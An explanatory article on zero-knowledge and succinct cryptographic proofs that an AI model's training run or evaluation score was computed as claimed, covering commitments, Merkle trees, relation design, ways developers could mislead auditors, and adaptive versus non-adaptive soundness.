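# Cryptographic proofs that an AI training run or evaluation result was computed as stated

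## The problem and the cryptography it needs

A proof of training is a short string of data that lets an outsider check whether an AI model came from a stated training procedure. A proof of evaluation does the same for a test score. In both cases the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret, and usually the training data too. Ideally, checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. The methods come from cryptography, where researchers have studied short proofs of long computations since the 1990s.

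Without such a proof, an outsider has few ways to check a developer's claims. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that trained models can leak examples from their training data, so institutions usually withhold both data and weights, and the public gets a model card (the developer's own summary) or a remote interface for sending queries. An outsider who doubts a reported score can query the interface, but cannot tell whether the model behind it is the one the developer tested. Repeating the training run would settle a claim about training, but the outsider would need the developer's data and code, as well as the hardware to run it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider this impractical even for academic papers.

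The obvious compromise is to show everything to an auditor who promises confidentiality. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues point out that the company under audit pays the auditor, that models change constantly and audits are expensive, and that some companies do not want to reveal a model even to an auditor. They also note that in finance everyone reads the same balance sheet the auditor certified, whereas a user of an AI service sees only a model's answers and has to trust that they come from the certified model.

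Regulators have reasons to want such checks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. The regulator learns of this mainly from the developer, who has two weeks to notify it under *Article 52*, also in the Commission's text. The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026 and can later evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with models above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in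 2028 at the earliest, and no other state requires this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting, but the audit clause does not require anyone to recompute a training run or a score.

### Prover, verifier and three algorithms

The party making the claim, here the developer, is the *prover*. The party checking it, here an auditor, a regulator or a user, is the *verifier*. The claim has a public part, the *statement* x, and a hidden part, the *witness* w, which is the data that makes the statement true.

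For a test score, Liang and colleagues' statement contains the model's architecture, the scoring rule, the test sequences, the claimed score, and a short value that identifies the weights without revealing them. Their witness contains the weights and all the intermediate values the network computes to produce the score.

A *relation* R is the set of pairs (x, w) that pass some fixed check, and x is true if there is at least one w for which (x, w) is in R. For a test score, the check runs the network on the test sequences and compares the result with the claimed number. NP is the class of problems where anyone who holds w can do such a check efficiently. The verifier does not hold w, so it cannot run the check itself, and the prover needs another way to convince it.

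A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, supplies it with three algorithms, here in the notation of Wu, in *Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*:

- Setup(1^λ) outputs a *common reference string*, or CRS: public parameters that every prover and verifier will use. The number λ sets the level of security. At λ = 128, an attack should take around 2^128 steps.
- Prove(crs, x, w) outputs the proof π.
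- Verify(crs, x, π) outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

Setup comes first and runs once. Some schemes tie it to one computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes this version, in which key generation takes the circuit for the machine-learning task as input and outputs a proving key and a verifying key. Changing the training code then requires new keys. In some schemes, whoever runs Setup could also keep the random numbers behind the CRS and use them to forge proofs, so a developer should not run it alone.

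A proof is non-interactive if the prover sends only one message. Anyone with the CRS can check that message later, including people the prover has never dealt with. An auditor who is convinced by questioning a developer in private has no comparable proof to give the public.

### What the proof has to guarantee

*Completeness* protects the honest developer. If the statement is true and the prover holds a witness, Verify accepts. In symbols, for every (x, w) in R,

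Pr[ Verify(crs, x, π) = 1 ] = 1, where crs ← Setup(1^λ) and π ← Prove(crs, x, w).

*Soundness* protects the verifier by requiring that no prover with feasible computing power can make Verify accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. An important detail in the exact definition is whether the prover must choose the statement before seeing the CRS. A stronger property, knowledge soundness, requires that the prover know a witness. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of boosted decision trees, requires this: anyone who outputs a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm produces from it. A SNARG with knowledge soundness is called a SNARK.

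Cryptographers call these schemes *arguments* because their soundness holds only against provers with feasible computing power. A proof in the strict sense would hold up even against a prover with unlimited time, which succinct schemes do not offer. Strings that Verify would accept for a false statement generally exist, and such a prover could find one by trying every string of the right length. Soundness means only that nobody can find such a string in practice, and it rests on assumptions about which problems are hard. People in the field still informally say "proof" for what is strictly an argument.

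*Succinctness*, under Wu's condition, requires the length of π to be at most poly(λ, log |R|), a polynomial in the security level and the logarithm of the size of the computation that checks the relation. For example, if each training operation counts as one unit of that computation and the proof grows with the square of the logarithm, going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations makes the proof about 8 percent longer. Wu's condition limits only the length, and a short proof can still be slow to verify. Liang and colleagues also want verification time to grow more slowly than the computation.

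In an early measurement, Garg and colleagues proved that a logistic regression, a simple classifier, had been trained as stated on 250,000 records with 1,024 features each. Training took two to three seconds, the data-dependent part of the proving took about an hour, and the verifier needed a few minutes. Checking the proof therefore took longer than retraining, though the proof was less than 10 percent of the size of the dataset. For a small image classifier, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that verification with a system named VeriML took 1.231 seconds, compared with 1.523 seconds for plain execution. In both cases, the verifier mostly gained the ability to check a run on data that it was not allowed to see.

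That ability comes from *zero-knowledge*. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, there must be a simulator, an efficient procedure that produces, without the witness, strings the verifier cannot distinguish from real proofs. Unlike a real prover, the simulator generates the CRS itself. The verifier could therefore have run the simulator to work out anything it could learn from a real proof.

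The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof, and the statement being proved remains public. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor still sees the architecture and the score. An auditor who asks for scores on many different test sets learns something about the model from those scores, even if the proofs leak nothing. Zero-knowledge is also separate from succinctness. A SNARG can leak its witness, so succinctness alone doesn't protect a developer's trade secrets.

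### Hash functions, commitments and Merkle trees

The statement has to refer to hidden weights and data without containing them. It usually does this with a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, outputs 256 bits. Some inputs must share an output, since there are more inputs than outputs. H is *collision resistant* if nobody can, in practice, find two inputs with the same output. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trying random inputs would take about 2^128 attempts.

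If a developer publishes the hash of a model today and shows different weights next year, the hashes will not match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes this way to commit to the states a fine-tuning run passes through. Hashing millions of numbers one after another would slow training, so the system cuts each array into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, then hashes the list of results.

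A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. The simplest kind is H(m, r), where H is a hash function, m is the data, and r is a long random string, sometimes called a salt. To *open* the commitment, the owner reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

- *Binding*: the owner cannot later open the commitment to different data. Doing so would take a collision in H.
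- *Hiding*: the commitment does not give the data away. This is the purpose of r. If m is a whole number between 0 and 96 and the owner publishes plain H(m), anyone can hash all 97 candidates and see which one fits.

Binding also lets an auditor enforce an order of events. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences. Because the commitment fixes the weights, the developer can't tune the model to the test after seeing it. Unlike a plain hash, their commitments represent each array of weights as a polynomial, and the developer can open the value of that polynomial at a single point.

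A *Merkle tree* is a commitment to a list that allows the owner to open one entry at a time. Take a dataset of four numbers: 1, 3, 2, 4. The owner hashes each number with its own salt, then hashes the results in pairs:

- h₁ = H(1, r₁), h₂ = H(3, r₂), h₃ = H(2, r₃), h₄ = H(4, r₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The owner publishes only the root. To open the third entry, the owner sends the number 2, its salt r₃, and the two hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from the number and the salt, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then a root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and checks that it matches the published root. The other three numbers stay hidden. Opening one entry in a list of a billion takes 30 such hashes, which total under a kilobyte with SHA-256.

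To open the third entry as 5 instead of 2, the owner needs a path from 5 that ends in the same root as the path from 2. At some level of the two paths, H must then produce the same output from two different inputs. This is a collision, so an owner who can cheat this way can also break the hash function.

Merkle trees are already in use for training records. *OVIG* (2026) is a protocol for checking training by a paid provider. The provider posts a Merkle root over the saved states of the run. Auditors then pick random intervals of the run, and Merkle openings show that the states revealed at the ends of each interval are the ones the provider committed to. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) keeps a ledger with the Merkle root of the training documents' ID numbers and a commitment to the weights at each recorded step.

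A record of this kind shows that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that it was true when written. The ledger's auditor recomputes the root, replays the chain of hashes, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and checks that the recorded metrics are consistent with each other. The auditor does not recompute any of the updates to the weights, so a trainer who recorded false but consistent entries from the start would pass. If the ID numbers are only labels, a trainer who changed a document's text but kept its number would also pass.

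### A training run as a list of equations

To prove that the entries are true, the prover must express "this run followed the stated procedure" in mathematical form, which is standardly a list of small equations between recorded values.

Take the smallest possible model, y = wx, with a single weight w. Training starts at w = 0 and sees two examples (x, y): first (1, 3), then (2, 4). These are the four numbers from the Merkle tree. The error measure is ½(wx − y)², whose derivative with respect to w is x(wx − y), so gradient descent with learning rate 1 updates the weight by the rule

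w ← w − x(wx − y).

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the numbers 0 to 96 exist and 97 wraps round to 0. This makes −1 equal to 96 and −3 equal to 94. Proof systems work modulo a prime because addition, multiplication and division are then exact. The weights in real models are fractions, so Liang and colleagues scale them up, round them to whole numbers and reduce the results modulo a prime. Practical systems choose a prime large enough that values in an honest computation do not wrap round.

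Each update breaks up into four equations: the prediction p, the error e, the gradient g and the new weight.

| No. | Equation | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ = w₀ · x₁ | 0 · 1 = 0 |
| 2 | e₁ = p₁ − y₁ | 0 − 3 = 94 |
| 3 | g₁ = x₁ · e₁ | 1 · 94 = 94 |
| 4 | w₁ = w₀ − g₁ | 0 − 94 = 3 |
| 5 | p₂ = w₁ · x₂ | 3 · 2 = 6 |
| 6 | e₂ = p₂ − y₂ | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 7 | g₂ = x₂ · e₂ | 2 · 2 = 4 |
| 8 | w₂ = w₁ − g₂ | 3 − 4 = 96 |

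The final weight is 96, that is, −1, which is a poor result. The model missed the second example by 2 before the second update and misses it by 6 afterwards, because the learning rate is far too high. The equations still hold, because they require only that the developer computed the run as stated, whether or not the training went well.

Suppose the developer claims a final weight of 50. Each equation fixes the value on its left from values that are already fixed, so anyone who starts from w₀ = 0 and the four data values and works down the list must get w₂ = 96. With any other final weight, including 50, at least one of the eight equations fails.

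The developer can choose which equation fails. Changing only the last line to 50 breaks equation 8, since 3 − 4 is not 50. Changing the gradient g₂ to 50 as well satisfies equation 8 (3 − 50 = −47 = 50) but breaks equation 7. With w₁ = 83, p₂ = 69, e₂ = 65 and g₂ = 33, the whole second update is correct (83 − 33 = 50), but the first update produces 3 instead of 83. Setting g₁ = 14, e₁ = 14 and p₁ = 17 moves the error back to equation 1, which fails because 0 · 1 is not 17.

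Checking every equation takes about as much computation as running the training again. Checking a random few takes less but gives a much weaker guarantee. A verifier who tests one of the eight equations will miss a single false one seven times in eight, and a real run has far more equations. Schemes that replay random steps of a recorded run have the same problem. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, a single false step goes undetected 99 times in 100. Liu and Sharma, whose method relies on such replays, address this by recording a compressed projection of the weights at every update. A change to the weights that leaves the projection intact must alter many coordinates, and they argue that this makes the change easier to detect.

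Succinct arguments let the verifier check a computation without replaying it. The prover encodes the list of equations as a claim about polynomials, so that one false equation changes the values at almost every point. The verifier then needs to check only a few points chosen at random.

A developer who wants a final weight of 50 can still get it by replacing the first example, (1, 3), with (1, 83). The first update then gives w₁ = 83, the second gives w₂ = 50, and all eight equations hold. In this toy model, a developer can reach any final weight by choosing the right y₁. The statement therefore includes a commitment to the data. Its public part is the Merkle root, the starting weight, the learning rate and the final weight (or a commitment to the final weight, if that is secret too). The witness is the four data values, their salts and the recorded values. The list of equations also includes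 those that recompute the root from the data, so that the prover cannot commit to one dataset and train on another.

Even so, the developer could have committed to (1, 83) in the first place. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authentic, so a prover free to forge it is outside the threat model. The paper describes this assumption as consistent with the existing work on proofs of training.

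## What exactly a training or evaluation proof states

A developer can give an auditor a valid proof of a true statement and still leave a false impression, depending on exactly what the proof covers. Most proposals use one of three relations. In the table, D is the training data, θ₀ is the initial weights, and the seed s is a number from which the training program derives all its random choices, such as the order of the examples. Train(D, θ₀, s) is the result of running the stated code for T updates. S is a test set, f(θ, S) is what a model with weights θ outputs on it, and L is the rule that turns those outputs into a score v.

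| Claim | Public | Hidden | Holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Code, settings and T; commitments to D, θ₀, s and the final weights θ | D, θ₀, s, θ, the salts and every intermediate value | The commitments open to these values, and θ = Train(D, θ₀, s) |
| (b) Outcome | Architecture, S, L and v; a commitment to θ | θ, its salt and the values the network computes on S | The commitment opens to θ, and v = L(f(θ, S)) |
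| (c) Bound | As in (a), plus the bound, such as a compute limit or a commitment to a list of excluded data | As in (a), plus any running totals | (a) holds, and the run respects the bound after every update |

### The process claim

Garg and colleagues proved relation (a) for logistic regression, and *ZKBoost* does so for boosted decision trees. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends it to neural networks. In that system, the developer commits to the weights after each update and attaches a proof that covers all updates so far, so nobody has to fix T in advance. This also lets the developer watch the score and stop when it happens to be good. An auditor who objects can require a fixed T or a public stopping rule.

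The statement should also specify where the initial weights θ₀ come from. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would control access to training data, points out that a developer could train first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. If θ₀ is the result of the first stage, relation (a) holds for the second stage, and the private dataset appears nowhere in the statement. The paper suggests a statistical test of whether θ₀ looks random. A stricter option is to include in the relation the rule that computes θ₀ from the seed. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2^256 starting points, while a network with only a thousand 8-bit weights has 2^8000 possible settings, so the developer has no realistic chance of finding a seed that produces weights it trained elsewhere. In fine-tuning, where θ₀ is meant to be a trained model, the statement should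 identify that model.

### The outcome claim

Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves relation (b), which contains no training data or updates. They chose this relation because the resources needed for the proof then don't depend on how long the training took. They also warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a purpose. The rule L can compute more than an average error. Their examples include the difference in error between two groups, and the error on a single text, where a very low value suggests that the model memorised it.

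Relations (a) and (b) are independent, so the process claim can be true even when the model is poor. In the earlier example, the one-weight model y = wx was trained on (1, 3) and then (2, 4), and the faithful run ended at w = −1. With this weight, the model predicts −1 and −2 instead of 3 and 4, so the sum of the squared errors on these two examples is L = (−4)² + (−6)² = 52.

Another developer skips the training and writes down w = 2. This model predicts 2 and 4, so L = 1, and the developer can prove that score. The process claim would be false for w = 2, because the stated procedure ends at −1.

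To show that the same model was trained and evaluated as stated, a developer must prove both claims about the same commitment to θ. Otherwise, the developer could prove that one model was carefully trained and that a different model scored well.

### Bounds on a whole run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Such protocols, they write, could also verify the amount of data and compute, and whether the developer trained on specific harmful sources. In the form of relation (c), the developer adds a counter or a check to each update. For compute, the counter follows

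u₀ = 0, uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + kₜ,

where kₜ is the number of operations in update t, and the relation requires that the counter never exceed the limit B. Since the total cannot fall, it is enough to check the last value. A ban on certain data needs a check on every batch (the group of examples used in one update).

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) writes out a bound on the mix of data. For each epoch, or pass over the data, the developer proves that

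Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ,

where eₜ marks the examples in batch t, M assigns each example to a category, and γ lists the quota for each category. With quotas of two English examples and one French one, an epoch that uses English, French and English passes, and a second French example would break the bound.

A compute bound covers only the run in the statement. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations on a first run, then starts a second run of the same size from the resulting weights. Each run can be proven to have stayed below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the final model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. To prevent this, the relation can require that the starting weights θ₀ either be generated from a seed or match the final commitment of an earlier proven run, whose operation count carries over. The count would still omit operations performed elsewhere, for instance on a larger model that wrote the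 training data.

Exclusion is harder to prove than inclusion. To show that a document was in the training data, a developer needs to prove only the update that used it. Showing that it was absent requires a proof covering every batch of the run and evidence that θ₀ did not already depend on the document. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes, among its tasks for future research, verifying that a given dataset was not used. Liu and Sharma's record supports both kinds of query, but its guarantee comes from random replays. A check for exact copies also misses paraphrases. A developer could paraphrase every excluded document, train on the paraphrases, and truthfully prove that none of the originals was in the data.

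### The best of 20 models

A developer has 20 models that do no better than chance on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, each getting 50 percent right in the long run. The developer runs all 20 on the same 100 questions and picks the one with the highest score.

One model's score has mean 50 and standard deviation √(100 · ½ · ½) = 5. The best of 20 independent scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 59. A single model gets 59 or more right about 4 percent of the time, while the best of 20 does so about 60 percent of the time.

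If the best score is 59, the developer commits to that model and proves relation (b) with v = 59. The proof is valid, since the committed weights did answer 59 of these questions correctly. The developer could have proved any of the other 19 scores, but picked the most favourable of 20 true statements. Soundness would stop the developer from proving a score of 75 for this model, because that statement is false. It does not prevent the selection, and neither would a stronger proof system or a harder cryptographic assumption.

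Relation (b) does not include an estimate of how the model will do on other questions. The score of 59 would be a reasonable estimate if the developer had tested only one model, but it is too high here. If the auditor now picks 100 fresh questions for the committed model, its expected score is 50.

The size of the effect depends on the number of questions and the number of models tried. The expected best score among 20 models is only 50.9 percent on a 10,000-question test, but among 1,000 models on a 100-question test it is about 66 percent. These figures assume the models' scores are independent. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from picking the best.

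### Choosing the seed

A developer can make the same kind of selection when proving the process claim. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of five datasets, changing only the seed, and compared their predictions with those of a reference model. A developer who wants the model to reject a particular loan applicant, for example, could search for a seed that produces that rejection, then truthfully prove that the model came from the stated procedure.

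Such a search could flip up to 13.5 percent of the reference model's confident predictions on one dataset of chess games, and 1.5 percent on a heart dataset. A prediction counted as confident if its probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55, which is a low threshold. Still, the developer needs to flip only the predictions it cares about.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a different statement, which has no seed in it. Logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights has exactly one best set of weights w\*, which depends only on the data and on λ. The developer proves that its weights w lie within a distance ε of w\*, however it found them. Nobody needs to know w\* for this. The gradient g(w) of the training error, penalty included, is zero at w\*, and the penalty makes it grow by at least λ per unit of distance. Therefore

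‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖g(w)‖ / λ.

If the gradient has length 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones. When Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 weight settings within this distance for each dataset, none of them flipped a confident prediction. A developer can still influence the result through the choice of data or λ, so the auditor has to establish those separately. The method also needs a training problem with a single optimum, and Tan and colleagues say it does not apply to neural networks of the kind Abbaszadeh and colleagues train.

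### Test questions, grading code and deployment

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, acknowledge that a model overfitted to a benchmark would pass every check in their system. Relation (b) holds for such a model as for any other. The auditor can use questions the developer has never seen, or ask for a proof of relation (c) with the test set as the excluded data. For a public benchmark, only the second option is available, and it has the paraphrase problem described above.

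Errors in L carry over into the score. If a grading program for multiple-choice questions marks an answer correct whenever the right letter appears anywhere in it, a model that always answers "A, B, C, D" gets 100 percent, and the developer can prove that score. Someone therefore has to read the grading code, and South and colleagues note that keeping the model's individual answers private adds to this work. Anyone can regrade the answers with better code if the developer publishes each one with its own proof. When only the final score is public, outsiders depend on L and cannot see whether an average hides poor results for a subgroup, as when a face recognition system does much better on white and male faces.

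The developer may then deploy a different model. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company could tune one model for safety and low bias, report its results, and serve users a version without that tuning because it performs better. Relation (b) would still be true of the tuned model, but that is irrelevant to users of the untuned one. The remedy is to also prove, for an individual answer, that the model with the committed weights produces this output from this input. Because such proofs are slow, South and colleagues let the provider answer at once and prove later, either for every query or only when a user challenges an answer.

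If a provider uses a substitute model for 5 percent of queries, 60 random challenges have about a 5 percent chance of missing all of those queries. Even a challenge to one of them reveals the substitution only if the two models give different answers. The later proof shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but South and colleagues concede that it does not show which model the provider actually ran.

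### Data under the wrong name

The proof fixes the training data but does not verify how the data is described. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each entry of the Merkle tree includes the example's source and licence, so the developer cannot change these labels later, but it could have entered false ones at the start.

An alternative is to let the owner of the data commit to it. Siddharth Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft, considers a bank which suspects that a company trained a credit model on stolen customer records. Showing the records to an auditor could itself violate European data protection law. In his protocol:

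- The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training.
- The company commits to its training data and proves each update of the model.
- For every training example, the company also proves either that it is in the bank's set or that it is not, without revealing the example.

The last step uses a *zero-knowledge set*, a commitment to a set that allows proofs that an item is in the set or that it isn't. This step adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per example, regardless of the dataset's size. In tests with different mixtures of bank records and other records, the protocol identified every bank record and flagged none of the others. An auditor could use the same check to require that all training examples come from an authorised set.

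In the thesis's protocol, the company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership check, but nothing ensures that the two commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on the stolen records and submit clean ones for the check. Sharma calls this gap the most urgent problem for future work. Even if it were closed, the check would detect only exact matches, so a company that changed one digit in each record would pass.

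### Who fixes what, and in which order

Several of these misleading claims depend on one party choosing something after seeing the other party's choice or the results. Requiring the parties to commit to their choices in a fixed order prevents this.

| Step | Who | What they fix | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor | The scoring rule L and the pass mark | Picking the measure on which the model happened to do well |
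| 2 | Data owners | Commitments to authorised or excluded data | Passing off other data as authorised |
| 3 | Developer | Training data, code, settings and T | Adjusting them to suit a known seed, or stopping at a lucky moment |
| 4 | Auditor or a public source | The seed | Searching for a favourable seed |
| 5 | Developer | The final weights | Changing the model once the test is known |
| 6 | Auditor | The test set S | Fitting the weights to the questions |

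Liang and colleagues use steps 1, 5 and 6, in that order. A developer can still train for an objective announced in advance. Their weight commitment can be reused for several audits, so an auditor worried about this can return later with an objective the developer did not know about. Step 6 helps only if the questions are new, because a developer may have trained on old ones long before step 5.

Choosing the seed in step 4 is difficult in practice. If each auditor supplies one, the developer has to train a separate model for each auditor, which Tan and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. A public source of random numbers (a *randomness beacon*) would serve all auditors at once, but everyone then has to trust the beacon. The developer could instead compute the seed by hashing its commitment to the training data, but it can commit to the same data with 1,000 different salts, get 1,000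 seeds, and keep the best. Hashing the data without a salt prevents this, but the developer must then prove that the hash matches the committed data, which takes considerable extra computation. Even then, the developer could get a new seed by dropping one unimportant example.

The order does not limit the number of attempts, so a developer could go through all six steps with 20 models and publish only the best result. The auditor can expose this by keeping a public list of all runs that reach step 3 and all tests that reach step 6. Readers can then see that a score of 59 was the best of 20.

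Training runs that the developer never registers would not appear on the list, and a proof about one run cannot show that there were no others. Evidence of unregistered runs has to come from outside the proof, such as from records of how the developer used its chips. Drawing the seed after step 3 makes secret trial runs less useful, because the developer can still learn from them which data and settings tend to do well, but not how the registered run will turn out.

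## Soundness when the prover chooses the claim

The weaker version of soundness assumes that a dishonest prover chooses its claim before Setup generates the CRS, while the stronger version holds even if the prover chooses its claim after seeing the CRS. A developer making claims about its own model can always wait until it has seen the CRS, so an auditor needs the stronger version.

### Two games with one line moved

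Cryptographers define soundness through a game between a dishonest prover and a *challenger*, who runs Setup honestly and decides whether the prover has won. The line whose position changes is in bold.

| Line | Non-adaptive game | Adaptive game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prover names the program that checks witnesses | The prover names the program that checks witnesses |
| 2 | **The prover names a statement x** | The challenger runs Setup and hands over the CRS |
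| 3 | The challenger runs Setup and hands over the CRS | **The prover names a statement x** |
| 4 | The prover outputs a proof π | The prover outputs a proof π |
| 5 | The prover wins if x is false and Verify accepts π | The prover wins if x is false and Verify accepts π |

A scheme is sound in either sense if every feasible prover has a negligible chance of winning the corresponding game. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security level λ grows.

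Mathialagan, Peters and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Adaptively Sound Zero-Knowledge SNARKs for UP*, write both definitions as probabilities. Non-adaptive soundness requires that for every false statement x and every feasible prover P,

Pr[ Verify(crs, x, π) = 1 ] ≤ negl(λ), where crs ← Setup(1^λ) and π ← P(crs).

Adaptive soundness requires that for every feasible prover P,

Pr[ Verify(crs, x, π) = 1 and x is false ] ≤ negl(λ), where crs ← Setup(1^λ) and (x, π) ← P(crs).

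In the first formula, x is fixed before the CRS is sampled, so the guarantee applies to each false statement separately. In the second, P outputs x, which can depend on every bit of the CRS.

Line 1 stays because some schemes tie Setup to one computation. *Adaptively-Sound Succinct Arguments for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Waters and Wu) builds the CRS around the circuit that checks witnesses. But if that circuit is a general interpreter that takes the training code as input, the code is part of x, and the developer can choose it after seeing the CRS.

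### Why the developer always plays the adaptive game

An auditor who relies on a scheme with only non-adaptive soundness must assume that the developer's claim does not depend on the CRS. Nothing supports that assumption for claims about training and evaluation.

The developer must have the CRS to make proofs, because Prove takes it as an input.

The CRS is also usually older than the claim, since many developers may use the same one for years. Mathialagan and colleagues call adaptive soundness the desired form of security because many applications publish a CRS and then have to handle statements that someone chooses later.

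The claim can't exist before training ends, because it contains a commitment to the final weights and perhaps a score, which even an honest developer doesn't know in advance. Honest and dishonest developers therefore follow the same order of events, so an auditor can't tell from the order whether a developer looked at the CRS before settling on a claim.

Finally, the developer picks the weights and the reported value, and often the code and the seed. Rules can limit this choice by taking the seed from a public source and having the auditor pick the test set, but the developer still picks the salt in its commitment. Each new salt gives a new commitment and so a new statement. With 256-bit salts, the developer can choose among about 2^256 versions of its claim even after the weights and score are fixed.

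A guarantee is of little use to an auditor if it fails when a developer tries to cheat by studying the CRS before choosing the weights. In some schemes, cheating this way is easy.

### A forgery in a matrix check

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' algorithm, from 1977, is a quick way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier multiplies both sides by a vector r and accepts if

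A(Br) = Cr.

This needs only matrix-vector products. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, compared with 10^12 for computing AB by the textbook method.

Suppose that Setup publishes r once, as the CRS. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p of about 2^128. Setup draws a random number t between 0 and p − 1 and publishes r = (1, t). Here t happens to be 10, and the matrices, written row by row, are

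A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The true product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier first computes Br = (5 + 60, 7 + 80) = (65, 87), and then

- A(Br) = (65 + 174, 195 + 348) = (239, 543)
- Cr = (19 + 220, 43 + 500) = (239, 543).

The two sides agree, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover had to choose a false C before Setup drew t. At least one row of C is then wrong, by amounts (d₁, d₂) that are not both zero. That row passes only if d₁ + d₂t = 0, and at most one value of t satisfies this. The false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, or about 1 in 2^128, which makes the check non-adaptively sound.

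A prover who already knows that t is 10 can add 10 to the first entry of a row and subtract 1 from the second. The claim becomes

C′ = [[29, 21], [43, 50]].

The first row of C′ gives 29 + 210 = 239 and the second row is unchanged, so C′r = (239, 543) and the verifier accepts. It will accept every time, because no randomness is left. If the prover had named the same C′ before the draw, the verifier would have accepted only if t had been exactly 10.

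A false matrix fails the check for almost every t. But once t is known, the prover can construct p² matrices that pass, by choosing the second entry of each row freely and solving for the first. Only one of these is the true product. Non-adaptive soundness covers only matrices chosen independently of the CRS, so it doesn't rule out a prover who reads the CRS and then claims one of the p² − 1 false matrices that pass.

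Adding a realistic t to an entry would make it so large that an auditor might notice. With wider matrices, a developer can avoid this by spreading small changes over the many entries of a row so that they cancel when the verifier multiplies by r.

In Freivalds' check, the verifier reads all three matrices in full and the prover has no hidden witness, so it is not a succinct argument. It is used here only to show the difference between the two notions of soundness. The forgery also no longer works if r depends on the claim, for instance if the prover must compute r by hashing A, B and C.

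Setup could also publish two vectors, neither a multiple of the other. The two checks together would then determine C completely, so no false matrix would pass, but the verifier would do more work than it takes to multiply A by B. Succinct arguments have a similar trade-off. A statement of n bits can take 2^n values, so a non-adaptive scheme becomes adaptively sound if its error for each statement is far below 2^−n. Wu notes that the proof then grows with n, so it is no longer short. This is because if some ℓ-bit string passes for a false statement, a random guess finds it with probability at least 2^−ℓ, so ℓ has to be larger than n. If the statement contains a one-megabyte test set, the proof would be longer than a megabyte.

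Waters and Wu get short proofs with adaptive soundness from a different construction, even though a 2011 theorem by Gentry and Wichs rules out the usual kind of security proof.

### Commitments with nothing inside

Adaptive soundness still isn't enough when the weights are secret. It rules out only proofs of false statements, and a statement about hidden weights can be true merely because suitable weights exist, even if the prover doesn't have them.

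A prover might claim that "some weights with this digest score 90 percent on this test", where the digest is a 256-bit hash. A network with a thousand 8-bit weights has 2^8000 possible settings. Even if only one setting in 2^1000 scores 90 percent, there are 2^7000 such settings, or about 2^6744 for each digest. If the hash function spreads its outputs evenly, practically every 256-bit string is therefore the digest of some model that scores 90 percent.

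A developer with no model could therefore publish 256 random bits as its commitment, and its claim would almost certainly be true, even though nobody knows weights that match the commitment or could find them in practice. Soundness doesn't prevent this. A Verify algorithm that accepted any string as a proof of this claim would meet the definition, because almost no statements of this form are false.

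A long salt makes the problem worse. With a 512-bit salt and a 256-bit digest, any given weights can produce almost any digest if the salt is suitable. The claim about the commitment then means only that weights scoring 90 percent exist. Binding doesn't help, because it only prevents a developer from finding two different openings, and this developer has no opening at all.

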